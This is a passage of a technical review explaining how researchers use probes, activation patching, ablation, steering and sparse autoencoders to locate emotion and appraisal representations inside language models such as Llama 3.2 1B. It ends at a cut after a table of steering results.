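# Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models

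## What does it mean to look inside a model for emotion inference?

Emotion inference is working out from a text which emotion a person in it feels, whether or not the text names that emotion. Large language models can often do this. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a model does by examining its internal computations. Researchers who apply it to emotion inference want to know which of the model's internal numbers represent the emotion, where in the computation they appear, and whether changing them changes the model's answer.

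The sentence "My dog passed away" names no emotion, yet almost any reader will say that the writer is grieving. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2023) pairs it with "the tyrant passed away", whose writer more likely feels relief. Both sentences report a death with the same verb, so readers rely on what they already know about pets and tyrants to infer different emotions. A model that answers "sadness" for the dog and "relief" for the tyrant has to combine the death with who died, somewhere between the input and the answer.

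### One sentence in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. Suppose a researcher gives the dog sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, and adds a question about what the writer feels, ending the prompt where the answer should begin. The model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers, called an activation. Each of the model's 16 layers then adds its output to these numbers, and the running total at each token is called the residual stream, or hidden state.

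What a layer adds has two parts. Its attention heads, 32 of them in this model, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms the activation at one token without looking at any other. If hₗ is the residual stream at some token after layer l, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the attention heads and mₗ that of the feed-forward layer. The model computes aₗ from the residual stream at this token and all earlier ones, and mₗ from the sum hₗ₋₁ + aₗ at this token alone. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, a layer-by-layer study of ten models, use this notation, which leaves out some rescaling steps.

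Information flows only forward through the text, so the activation at "dog" contains nothing about the death, which comes two words later. The model can first combine information about the dog and the death at "passed" or "away", at the full stop, or at some token of the question that follows. Whatever the model has worked out must reach the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its answer there.

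After the final layer, the model converts the activation at the last token into logits, one score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers who study emotion inference usually compare only the logits of a fixed list of emotion labels. Tak and colleagues did so because the words that Llama 3.2 1B chose freely rarely matched the ones people had chosen. If the list includes "sadness" but not "grief", however, the comparison can't show whether the model distinguishes the two.

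### Inferring, producing and having an emotion

A model infers an emotion when it labels the dog sentence "sadness", and produces emotional text when it writes a letter of condolence. It can do either without the other. For example, it can correctly label a furious letter in neutral language, or write a bleak poem that contains no person whose feelings it must infer. Having an emotion would be a state of the model itself, and neither ability establishes that state, since even a doctor can recognise a patient's panic while calm.

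Careful researchers mostly distinguish between these. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, think it plausible that models capture the emotions in language even if they have none of their own. The AI company Anthropic uses an intermediate term, "functional emotions", for emotion-like patterns of behaviour driven by internal representations of emotion concepts, without claiming that the model feels anything. The term comes from a 2026 study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes that study as the field's current reference point.

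Most of the experiments on reading emotion from text concern inference. In practice, the distinction between inference and production is less clear, because an easy way to check whether an internal change matters is to let the model write and see whether the text turns sad. That result is mainly evidence about production, and it bears on inference only if the model uses the same internal numbers when it processes someone else's sentence.

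### Three ways of describing an emotion

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, so anyone who wants to find one in a network has to borrow a scheme first.

Theories of basic emotions hold that all people share a small set of distinct emotions. Paul Ekman's set is fear, anger, joy, sadness, disgust and surprise. Robert Plutchik's has eight, which mix like colours. If an experimenter adopts such a theory, emotion inference becomes a classification task. This suits the dog sentence well enough but suits the tyrant sentence badly, since relief is on neither list.

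Dimensional theories replace the categories with scales. The usual two are valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal, how intense or calm it is. Sadness and anger both have low valence but differ in arousal. Hollowell traces the idea to Charles Osgood's studies of the 1950s, in which similar dimensions were the most prominent when people judged the meanings of words. Scales let researchers measure the distance between emotions, so a model's near miss counts as a small error. But fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so valence and arousal hardly separate them. Some researchers therefore add dominance, how much power a person feels over the situation.

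In appraisal theories, a person evaluates a situation (is it pleasant, did I see it coming, who caused it, can I do anything about it?), and the emotion follows from the answers or, in some versions, consists of them. In ratings that Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth published in 1985, guilt and anger are both unpleasant, at 0.60 and 0.85 on a standardised scale, but guilt scores 1.31 on the person's own responsibility, while anger scores −0.94. Appraisal theories best explain why the dog and tyrant examples differ, because the two deaths differ in pleasantness and in how well they fit the writer's goals.

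Appraisals alone, however, are evidently not enough to identify an emotion. Smith and Ellsworth could pick out which of 15 emotions a person felt from six appraisals only 42% of the time. Troiano and colleagues trained a classifier on 21 appraisals that people had reported about their own experiences, without showing it the text, and it reached an F1 score of 0.35 over 13 labels. (F1 combines the share of a label's cases that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label; 1 is perfect, and random guessing gave 0.08.) A classifier given only the text reached 0.59.

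### Where the labels come from

Every experiment also needs texts with known emotions. One widely used collection is crowd-enVENT, which Troiano and colleagues built in 2021 with paid participants from an online platform. Each writer received an emotion and completed a sentence of the form "I felt anger when/because…" with an event from their own life. They then rated 21 appraisal statements, such as "The event was sudden or abrupt", from 1 to 5. The collection has 6,600 short texts by 2,379 people. There are 13 labels, made up of four pleasant emotions (joy, pride, trust and relief), seven unpleasant ones (sadness, anger, fear, disgust, boredom, shame and guilt), surprise, and "no emotion". Guilt and shame have 275 texts each, and every other label has 550. Tak and colleagues give the totals as 6,800 texts and 23 appraisals, but *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating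 Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), which reuses the collection, gives the original figures.

The events people described in the early rounds were repetitive. People who were asked about sadness wrote about loss and illness, and those asked about joy wrote about births and exams. The researchers then gave people lists of topics to avoid, which made the events more varied.

For 1,200 of the texts, five other people then read the text and guessed the writer's emotion and appraisals. Three dots replaced every emotion name, but a masked text may still contain other words that give the emotion away. One text labeled "fear", for example, reads "I felt . . . when i had a night terror". Anyone who wants a keyword-free text, one that conveys the emotion through the situation alone, therefore has to check for more than emotion names.

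The readers' guesses show why no label is simply correct. One writer felt pride at having put together a funeral service for an aunt, but all five readers chose sadness. Another wrote "Breaking up with my partner" under "no emotion", and again every reader chose sadness. Some mismatches were milder, such as joy for pride when someone had saved up and bought a horse. Tak and colleagues calculate that readers matched the writer's label about half the time, compared with about 7% by chance. The writer's label carries weight because the writer was there, but the researchers had asked the writer to remember an event with that emotion, and many events involve more than one.

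This explains an odd result in the same study. The text classifier that reached 0.59, a version of the language model RoBERTa further trained on 4,860 of the texts, beat the majority vote of the five readers, which reached 0.56. The classifier was trained on thousands of writers' labels, which the readers had not seen. Its biggest gains came on "trust" and "no emotion", labels that writers used in ways a newcomer would hardly guess. Some of what it learned was probably how this particular crowd answered this questionnaire, so its higher score is weak evidence that it understood the writers better than people did.

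Interpretability researchers also face this problem. If a model answers "sadness" for the funeral, it is correct by the readers' label but not by the writer's. Tak and colleagues dealt with this by analysing only texts on which the model and the writer agreed. This is a sensible way to find cases where the mechanism works, but it means their results describe the easier texts.

### The methods

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. Run the model on many labelled texts, store the activation x at one layer and token for each, and fit

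ŷ = Wᵀx + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. For Llama 3.2 1B and 13 emotions, W has 2,048 rows and 13 columns, so ŷ is a list of 13 scores, and the highest one is the probe's guess. For a rating such as valence, one column of weights is enough, and ŷ is the predicted rating. The test is accuracy on texts that played no part in the fitting. If a probe does well there, information that predicts the emotion is present in the activation, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

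However, the probe might be detecting something other than the emotion. "Spider" and "hospital" are among the most frequent nouns in crowd-enVENT's fear texts, and "degree" and "award" are among the most frequent in its pride texts, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting the topic. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A failed linear probe is just as hard to interpret, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly. When Tak and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B rose considerably.

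To find out what the model uses, one has to intervene. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text, stores an activation, and puts it in place of the corresponding activation while the model processes another text. Suppose that the stored activation comes from the last token of the tyrant prompt and goes into the last token of the dog prompt. With invented logits, the outcome might look like this:

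| Run | Logit of "sadness" | Logit of "relief" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, untouched | 5.0 | 1.0 | +4.0 |
| Tyrant, untouched | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| Dog, with an early-layer activation from the tyrant run | 4.8 | 1.1 | +3.7 |
| Dog, with a middle-layer activation from the tyrant run | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The early patch has almost no effect, because attention has not yet brought much information about the tyrant to the last token. The middle-layer patch changes the answer to "relief". It moves the difference by 5.5 of the 7 points that separate the two unpatched runs, or 79%. In this made-up case, most of the information that decides between the labels has therefore reached the last token by that layer.

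A patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that point, including both the politics and the emotion. A stricter version, directional patching, replaces only the part of the activation that lies along one chosen direction. Patching a full hidden state in a late layer will nearly always succeed, because the last token's activation there already largely determines the next word, and the patch may do no more than transfer the word "relief".

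Ablation, or knockout, removes a component's contribution to test how the model's performance changes. The researcher can set the component's activation to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts or with random numbers of the same overall size. Directional ablation removes only one direction from the activation. If the model then stops distinguishing sadness from relief but still does other tasks, the component mattered for this one. The comparison with other tasks is needed because ablation can damage the model generally, for example if later layers never normally receive a zero. Ablation can also make an important component look dispensable, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss.

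Steering adds a direction v to an activation x instead of removing one, changing the activation to x + βv, where β sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, or it may be an emotion vector, which is the average activation over texts about one emotion minus the average over all emotions. If the output shifts as expected, adding the direction is enough to shift it, but this doesn't show that the model relies on that direction without steering. Strong steering takes activations outside their normal range, and a direction that simply raised the logits of gloomy words would also make the text gloomier.

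All of these methods need a place or a direction to test, and single neurons make poor candidates. As Wu and colleagues note, a typical neuron responds to diverse and apparently unrelated inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where c is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, a "feature", and nearly all the amounts f are zero for any given token. At layer 9 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Wu and colleagues used an SAE that offers about 16,000 features for an activation of 3,584 numbers. Researchers look at what switches a feature on and give it a name, and they can steer with it or ablate it like any other direction.

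Labeling the features is the weak point. An SAE finds directions without saying what they mean, and its reconstruction is only approximate. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers decide that a feature is about emotion. Wu and colleagues collected every feature that became active on any of up to ten words for each of 26 emotion categories. For English, this gave them 8,249 features, about half of those available, and many of these probably have uses that have little to do with emotion.

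### From sentiment to emotion

The work began with sentiment, which is simpler than emotion: whether a text is positive or negative. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford et al., 2017) examined a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one character at a time. The network had been trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. A linear classifier on its activations scored 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of film-review sentences, where the previous best was 90.2%, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). A single unit carried almost all of the sentiment signal and directly influenced the text that the network generated. Presumably, keeping track of whether the reviewer liked the product makes the rest of the review easier to predict.

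Six years later, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for the same thing in two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia. They fed the models template reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" and derived a sentiment direction by five different methods, one of which used only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical, and close to zero with a random direction. A word's position along the direction also changed with its context, which would not happen if each word had a fixed score. In "You never fail", the word "fail" starts out negative and turns positive after a few layers. Over 27 such negations, the sign flipped in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

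More surprisingly, Tigges and colleagues found that the model had gathered the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that closes it. One set of prompts described two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, then mentioned an invitation to a gala and ended with "John feels very". The researchers compared the logits of "excited" and "nervous". Patching the attention values at the words about who likes parties, while holding the commas fixed, cut the difference between the logits by 38%, and patching the commas alone cut it by 37%. When they inserted 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, the full stop ending the preference had 1.15 times the effect of the words before it. This fits the forward flow of information in the model, from earlier tokens to later ones.

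The same held for real reviews. From the Treebank they took sentences with at least one comma that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, with chance at 50%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy to 62%, a loss of 76% of the margin above chance. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of the margin. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The model therefore relies heavily on the sentiment direction to classify these reviews, and nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas, which have no sentiment of their own.

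Tigges and colleagues do not settle whether they found one universal sentiment direction or only the largest part shared by several more specific ones. This is a serious gap for emotion inference, because sadness, anger and fear are all negative. Film reviews also tend to state their verdict outright. The party stories are closer to the dog sentence, since the words "excited" and "nervous" don't appear before the answer, but "loves" and "hates" do, and they largely reveal it.

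## Where in the network is the emotion of a text worked out?

In the most closely studied models, the emotion of a text becomes readable at the last token of the prompt around the middle layers, and changing the activations there can change the model's answer. Tak and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, having applied probes, patching and knockouts to the same ten models. Other studies find the emotion in much earlier or much later layers, mostly because they measured something different.

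### Ten models and one question

The ten models come from five families (Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral). They have 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and 16 to 42 layers. All are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them first to predict text and then to follow instructions.

Each prompt contains the question "What are the inferred emotions in the following contexts?" and two solved examples, "My first child was born" with the answer "joy" and "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness". A text from crowd-enVENT follows, and the prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be an emotion label. Every model matched the writer's label in roughly 40% of cases or more, not far below human readers. The analysis of each model used only the texts where it matched the writer's label, at least 2,700 per model.

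### Layer by layer through Llama 3.2 1B

Tak and colleagues first trained linear probes at the last token of the prompt. At every layer, they probed the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward layer, and the residual stream. In all ten models, the accuracy of the residual-stream probes rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle, by layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. The nonlinear probe did much better than the linear probes in the early layers but levelled off at about the same point.

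Next, the researchers patched last-token activations from a source text into a text with a different emotion. They patched five consecutive layers at once, because the larger models tended to keep their original answer when fewer layers were patched. A patch counted as a success only if the model then gave the source text's label. Some patches changed the label to a similar emotion, and these counted as failures.

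In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the residual stream had no effect in the early layers. From about layer 10 through the final layer, it usually transferred the emotion label, as full patches in late layers nearly always do. Patches of attention and feed-forward outputs are more informative because they copy only what a few layers add. Attention patches worked at layers 9 to 11 and feed-forward patches slightly later, but neither worked well near the end of the network. The other nine models showed the same pattern in their own middle layers.

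To find out which of these contributions the answer depends on, the researchers then knocked out components at the last token. When they did this one layer at a time in Llama 3.2 1B, knocking out attention at layer 10 clearly lowered accuracy, and by more than knocking out the feed-forward layer there. Knocking out attention in later layers hardly affected the answer, even when they did it at every token.

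Finally, they recorded for each layer which three tokens the last token attended to most. In the early layers, these were mostly tokens that give the prompt its structure. Emotionally important words in the text first stood out in layer 9. In the last few layers, the last token attended mainly to itself.

Tak and colleagues propose a mechanism that fits these findings. In the sentence "My dog passed away", for example, the last token holds little information about the death in the first eight or so layers. Attention heads in layers 9 to 11 then gather emotional information from the earlier tokens and add it to the last token's residual stream. The feed-forward layers that follow turn this information into a representation that favours the answer "sadness", and the remaining layers add little to the choice of label.

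The last token of the prompt seems to be the important one. Among the final five tokens, probes did better at later tokens, and patching identified particular layers only at the last. The researchers found no sign that the end of the text itself mattered more. They had suspected it might, as punctuation did for sentiment in work by Tigges and colleagues. Some of the information may still gather at the end of the text, since patching one token at a time can miss information that several tokens hold jointly.

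Layers 9 to 11 might simply be where any short answer reaches the last token. To check, the researchers kept the prompt format but asked for the first word of each text, so the answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". For this task, the most effective attention patches were in the final layers, and success was less concentrated in particular layers. The middle layers therefore do something that copying a word doesn't require. But finding the first word requires no understanding of the text. A question about the topic, such as whether the text concerns work or family, would have been a stricter control, and it might well depend on the same layers as emotion.

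### How far the evidence goes

A five-layer window is coarse, covering nearly a third of a 16-layer model. A patch centred on layer 10 changes layers 8 to 12. Tak and colleagues repeated the attention patches for Llama 3.2 1B with windows of one and three layers. Success fell as the window shrank, which suggests that several layers contribute to moving the emotion, even in this model, the smallest. The peak stayed at layer 10, where the single-layer knockouts also did their damage, so the location is fairly secure for this model. For the other nine it is only approximate, although five layers are a much smaller share of a model with 42.

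Leaving out the model's errors also makes the probe results ambiguous. In the remaining texts, the writer's label always matches the model's answer, so a probe that predicts the writer's emotion also predicts the word that the model is about to produce. Nobody can tell from these texts alone which of the two the activation represents. Errors could separate them, because the label and the answer differ. For example, if a writer felt pride at organising a funeral but the model answers "sadness", a probe on the middle layers might find pride, sadness or both. Errors would also help to show whether the model goes wrong because the right information never reaches the last token or because later layers process it incorrectly.

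A probe can also be much more accurate than the model's own answers. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trained classifiers on activations from three Llama models that had processed tweets labelled with one of six emotions. Their best classifier for Llama 3.2 1B was right 79% of the time, compared with 21% for the model itself when simply asked for the emotion. The model may fail to use information it has, but the classifier was also trained on 6,000 labelled tweets and could learn from them how emotions are labelled in this dataset.

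This gap narrows in larger models. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) compared probes with direct questions in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the probe scored 72% and the model's own answers scored 51%. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 81% and 79%.

The attention result also largely failed to replicate on two of the original ten models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, repeated the patching with essentially the same prompt and windows of up to five layers, but with only six emotions. Patching attention or feed-forward outputs rarely changed the answer, and only patches to the residual stream worked well. They conclude that the information is distributed across layers.

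The two studies' results conflict for these two models, and the difference in the number of labels doesn't obviously explain why. Tak and colleagues had already noticed that narrow patches have less effect in larger models, so a weaker effect was partly to be expected. For now, the claim that a few attention layers gather the emotion is best supported in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model either team tested. Patching the residual stream works in both studies, but it shows only that the last token has the information by a certain depth, not which components brought it there. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) studies emotion inference with sparse autoencoders and uses only the residual stream, because the residual stream combines the outputs of the attention and MLP layers.

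### Six answers from one model

Several teams have looked for where the emotion of a text is worked out in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. Comparing their results can show how much the answer depends on the method.

Zhang and Zhong used the largest collection, about 400,000 English texts in the style of Reddit comments. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, sorted real comments into Ekman's six emotions and "neutral", rewrote some of the neutral ones to add emotion, and composed about 60,000 new texts. The researchers probed the last token at five depths. At the input, before any layer had brought in information from earlier tokens, accuracy was at chance, 14%. In Llama 3.2 3B, it reached 74% a quarter of the way through the layers and peaked at 78% halfway. In Qwen3-4B, it reached 64% after a quarter of the layers and peaked at 80% after three quarters. Because Qwen3-32B supplied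 the labels, these figures measure agreement with that model and not with people. The probed depths are seven layers apart in Llama and nine in Qwen, so the true peaks could be several layers away.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. They averaged the activations over all tokens of a description instead of using only the last token's. Their probe reached 64% at layer 11 and did about equally well from layer 8 to layer 17. A classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no language model, reached 55%, so using the model's activations added nine percentage points over word choice alone.

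They also measured attention while the model wrote a reply. Emotion-related tokens in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the message, mostly in layers 10 to 15. This resembles the attention pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, but the researchers chose the emotion-related tokens by their activations at layer 11, which may bias the result towards nearby layers.

Di Palma and colleagues gave the model tweets with no instruction. For each number in the activation, they took the average, highest and lowest value over all tokens. They combined these values and found the emotion most readable in the first layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar used the same tweets and crowd-enVENT, but varied the instruction. The table gives the first layer at which each kind of probe reached its best accuracy. Only the layers are comparable between studies, because the number of labels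 differs, and some studies may number their layers one higher or lower than others.

| Study | Texts and instruction | Tokens | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Palma and colleagues | Tweets, no instruction | All, combined | 1 | 82% |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Tweets, no instruction | Last | 4 | 69% |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Situations, no instruction | All, averaged | 11 | 64% |
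| Maheswaran and Desarkar | crowd-enVENT, question with two examples | Last | 13 | 81% |
| Zhang and Zhong | Reddit-style texts, chat format | Last | 14 | 78% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Tweets, question about the emotion | Last | 22 | 82% |

Estimates for the same model thus range from layer 1 to layer 22. The choice of tokens explains the layer 1 result. In that layer, the activation at each token still mostly reflects the token itself, so a classifier given all the tokens of a tweet can detect a word like "terrified" even though the model has hardly begun to relate the words to one another. At the last token, this information is available only after attention has moved it there. An early peak for combined tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred anything. The type of text also matters, since averaging over descriptions of situations gave a peak in the middle layers.

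Whether the prompt asks for the emotion also matters. Maheswaran and Desarkar showed this most clearly with the tweets in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Without an instruction, accuracy at the last token reached 57% by layer 3, then fell slowly to 51% by layer 21. When the prompt began "What is the emotion expressed in the following context?", accuracy was 63% at layer 7 and rose to 81% by layer 25. Their explanation is that all of a model's layers serve to predict the next token, so information about the emotion stays and becomes clearer if that token should name an emotion, while later layers can replace it with information more useful for the prediction if the model only has to continue a tweet.

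This explains much of the conflict between Di Palma and colleagues, who gave no instruction, and Tak and colleagues, whose prompts all called for a label. But Maheswaran and Desarkar also tried a longer instruction, to check whether prompt length mattered. It asked the model to infer the primary emotion from the overall tone, and accuracy on the tweets never rose above 58%, almost the same as with no instruction. So asking for the emotion is not enough by itself. Something about the wording must also matter, and the experiment doesn't show what.

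Finally, the layer with the highest accuracy is not very informative when accuracy barely changes between layers. On crowd-enVENT, with the two solved examples in the prompt, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 80% and 82% from layer 12 to the last layer, so which of these 20 layers scores highest is close to luck. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, repeated the probing on six models and found that the best layer ranged from 52% to 100% of the way through the network, but all of these layers scored almost perfectly. The layer at which accuracy stops rising is more informative, and for questions about the emotion of crowd-enVENT texts it lies around the middle of the network.

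### What is special about the later layers?

Maheswaran and Desarkar nevertheless locate a common representation of emotion in the later layers, based on what they call reading vectors. To get the vector for anger, they paired angry texts with texts about other emotions, subtracted the activations within each pair, and took the main direction along which the differences varied. They then tested whether the angry text in a new pair lay further along that direction than its partner, which would happen half the time by chance.

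For crowd-enVENT in Llama 3.1 8B, the six vectors were right in 86% to 97% of pairs, and each was most accurate at a layer between 22 and 31. Vectors from a different collection, made up of texts that a language model wrote to evoke an emotion without naming it, did just as well. In the early layers of Gemma 2 9B, vectors for the same emotion from two collections could point in opposite directions, but they became similar from the middle layers onward. A direction found in one kind of text therefore works for another in the later layers. The emotion may still have become readable earlier, in a form that varied more with the text and the prompt.

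### Why removing the emotion points later than reading it

Information can first become detectable by a probe many layers away from where ablating it still changes the answer.

Suppose a researcher erases all information about sadness from the last token at layer 5 of Llama 3.2 1B while the model processes the dog sentence. The activations at "dog", "passed" and "away" are unchanged. If the proposed mechanism is right, the attention heads in layers 9 to 11 then copy the emotional information to the last token, and the answer is still "sadness". Erasing the same information at layer 13 does more damage, because few layers remain to restore it and their attention goes mainly to the last token itself. Even if the researcher erases the sadness at every token in layer 5, later layers might work it out again from what is left, such as the fact that a pet has died. The damage therefore grows with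 depth, and a study that looks only for the layer where erasure does the most damage will identify a late one, although the emotion reached the last token in the middle layers.

Knocking out a layer's attention output removes only what that layer's attention adds. This does the most harm at layer 10 in this model, where the information about emotion arrives, and little harm later, when the residual stream already contains it. Knocking out the whole residual stream removes all the information that has built up by that layer. Tak and colleagues found that this does serious damage at every depth, so it doesn't show where the emotion is worked out.

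Steering provides some evidence that later layers can undo an early change. Tak and colleagues added the direction their probe had learned for an emotion to the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B, three layers at a time. In the early layers, this failed to produce the chosen label. After layer 9 it worked much better, especially at high strength. Changes to appraisals also had sensible effects only in the middle layers. The researchers think that later layers overwrite the early changes. But the early probes were also less accurate, so early steering may have failed because the directions were poor. A more direct test would be to erase the emotion in an early layer and then probe later layers to see whether it comes back.

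Late layers also turn what the model has worked out into a particular next word. Maheswaran and Desarkar observed this with EmoBench, a multiple-choice test about complicated emotional situations. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into logits as if that layer were the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers of the answer options gained probability only in the later layers. In Gemma 2 9B, they gained some probability early on, lost it, and regained it at the end. The option numbers don't name emotions, so their late rise reflects the form of the answer.

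The EmoBench results also show that models may struggle with harder cases even when emotions can be read from their activations. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option out of six only 27% of the time when it answered directly, and 43% when it first reasoned in writing. Reasoning barely changed Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, which was 44% without it and 46% with it.

Two other findings of late activity may have a similar explanation. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of how models produce emotional text, found that the directions for each emotion hardly change across the later layers, with cosine similarities typically above 0.90. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) found that neurons selective for emotion in Llama 3.1 8B are rare in the first 25 layers and concentrated near the top, where they may help to choose an emotion word. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, such neurons are common in both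 the bottom and the top layers. The order in which a model with 1 billion parameters processes emotion may therefore not hold for a model with 70 billion.

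## Does the model judge the situation before it names the emotion?

By the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the last token of the prompt holds enough information to name the writer's emotion. The model might associate certain words and events directly with "sadness", or it might first work out facts about the situation, such as how pleasant it was and who caused it, and derive the emotion from those. Tak and colleagues used appraisal theory to look for the second process.

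### Three stories about a gate

Suppose someone writes that their dog ran out through an open gate and a car killed it. If the writer left the gate open, they will probably feel guilt. If a neighbour left it open, anger is more likely, and if a storm blew it open, sadness. The loss is the same in all three stories and all three emotions are unpleasant, but the stories differ in agency, meaning who or what caused the event. Appraisal theory therefore predicts that sadness will turn into guilt if the writer's own responsibility increases and everything else stays the same.

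A model with the same structure would represent agency in its activations separately from the emotion, and before the emotion is settled. Changing that representation alone should change the model's answer from "sadness" to "guilt". Removing it should make the model confuse guilt with sadness but still distinguish both from joy. A probe that can read agency from the activations isn't enough evidence of this structure, because agency can also be inferred from the emotion: if a text expresses guilt, the writer feels responsible.

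Not every appraisal theory requires a strict order in people. *The CODA Model*, a review of theories about music-induced emotions, describes a version in which each appraisal can influence the rest of the emotion before the other appraisals are complete, and the rest of the emotion can feed back into the appraisals. A transformer can't produce this feedback within a single token because later layers never alter earlier ones. So the strict order is the easiest version to test in a model, but a model without it might still resemble people.

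### One probe for each appraisal

The crowd-enVENT collection suits this question because the writers rated their own appraisals. One writer labelled "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" as pride and rated it 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the degree to which someone else caused the event. The fear text "A housemate came at me with a knife" was rated 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

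Tak and colleagues chose appraisals that earlier research had linked closely to emotions. For each appraisal, they trained a linear probe at the last token in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Each probe's weights form a direction, written vₐ for appraisal a, which the researchers later used for steering. They scored each probe by how much of the variation in ratings it predicted on new texts.

The probes could not detect appraisals in the early layers, but they improved towards the middle layers, and none gained much after layer 10. The emotion probes levelled off at the same layer, so the timing gives no evidence that appraisals come first.

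The researchers then compared directions. Their emotion probe has its own column of weights wₑ for each emotion e, and the cosine similarity

sim(a, e) = vₐᵀwₑ / (‖vₐ‖ ‖wₑ‖)

is 0 if the appraisal and emotion directions are at right angles. They did this for pleasantness and other-agency, and at every layer the pattern was broadly what a psychologist would expect. The similarities were strongest in the early layers, began to fade around layer 10, and were close to zero at the end. From this, Tak and colleagues conclude that appraisals are a foundation for the model's representation of emotion, and that the structure disappears once the later layers turn to other work.

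### How to change one appraisal and leave the others alone

Appraisals overlap. Pleasant events also tend to support a person's goals, so a researcher who adds the pleasantness direction to an activation will probably change the goal appraisal too. Tak and colleagues therefore removed from each direction whatever it shared with the other appraisals:

zₐ = (I − P₋ₐ)vₐ, with P₋ₐ = V₋ₐ(V₋ₐᵀV₋ₐ)⁻¹V₋ₐᵀ

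The columns of V₋ₐ are the directions of all the other appraisals. Multiplying vₐ by P₋ₐ gives the part of vₐ that a combination of those directions can reproduce, and multiplying vₐ by the identity matrix I leaves it unchanged. So zₐ is what remains of vₐ after subtracting the part it shares with the other directions.

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let pleasantness have the direction v₁ = (1, 0) and another appraisal the direction v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1. The shared part of v₁ is its product with v₂, 0.6, times v₂ itself, which gives (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting this from v₁ leaves

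z₁ = (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48)

The vector z₁ = (0.64, −0.48) is at right angles to v₂, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. To steer, the researcher rescales z₁ to length 1, which gives (0.8, −0.6), and adds it to the activation with strength β. With β = 1, the predicted pleasantness rises by 0.8 and the other predicted appraisal doesn't change. Adding v₁ instead would raise predicted pleasantness by 1 and the other appraisal by 0.6.

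However, the procedure doesn't separate an appraisal from the emotions, because V₋ₐ contains only appraisals. Suppose the direction for joy in this example is also (1, 0). Adding the rescaled z₁ then also raises the score for joy by 0.8. The model may now answer "joy" more often even if it doesn't derive joy from pleasantness.

### Changing appraisals at layer 9

Tak and colleagues applied these changes to all the texts at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B and counted how often the model gave each emotion label. They also changed two appraisals at once by adding or subtracting both directions before removing the overlap with the other directions. The table gives the main results. The results for pairs of appraisals come from the middle layers in general.

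| Change | Labels that became more common |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness up | Joy, pride |
| Pleasantness down | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| Other-agency up | Anger |
| Other-agency down | Guilt |
| Pleasantness up, other-agency up | Joy |
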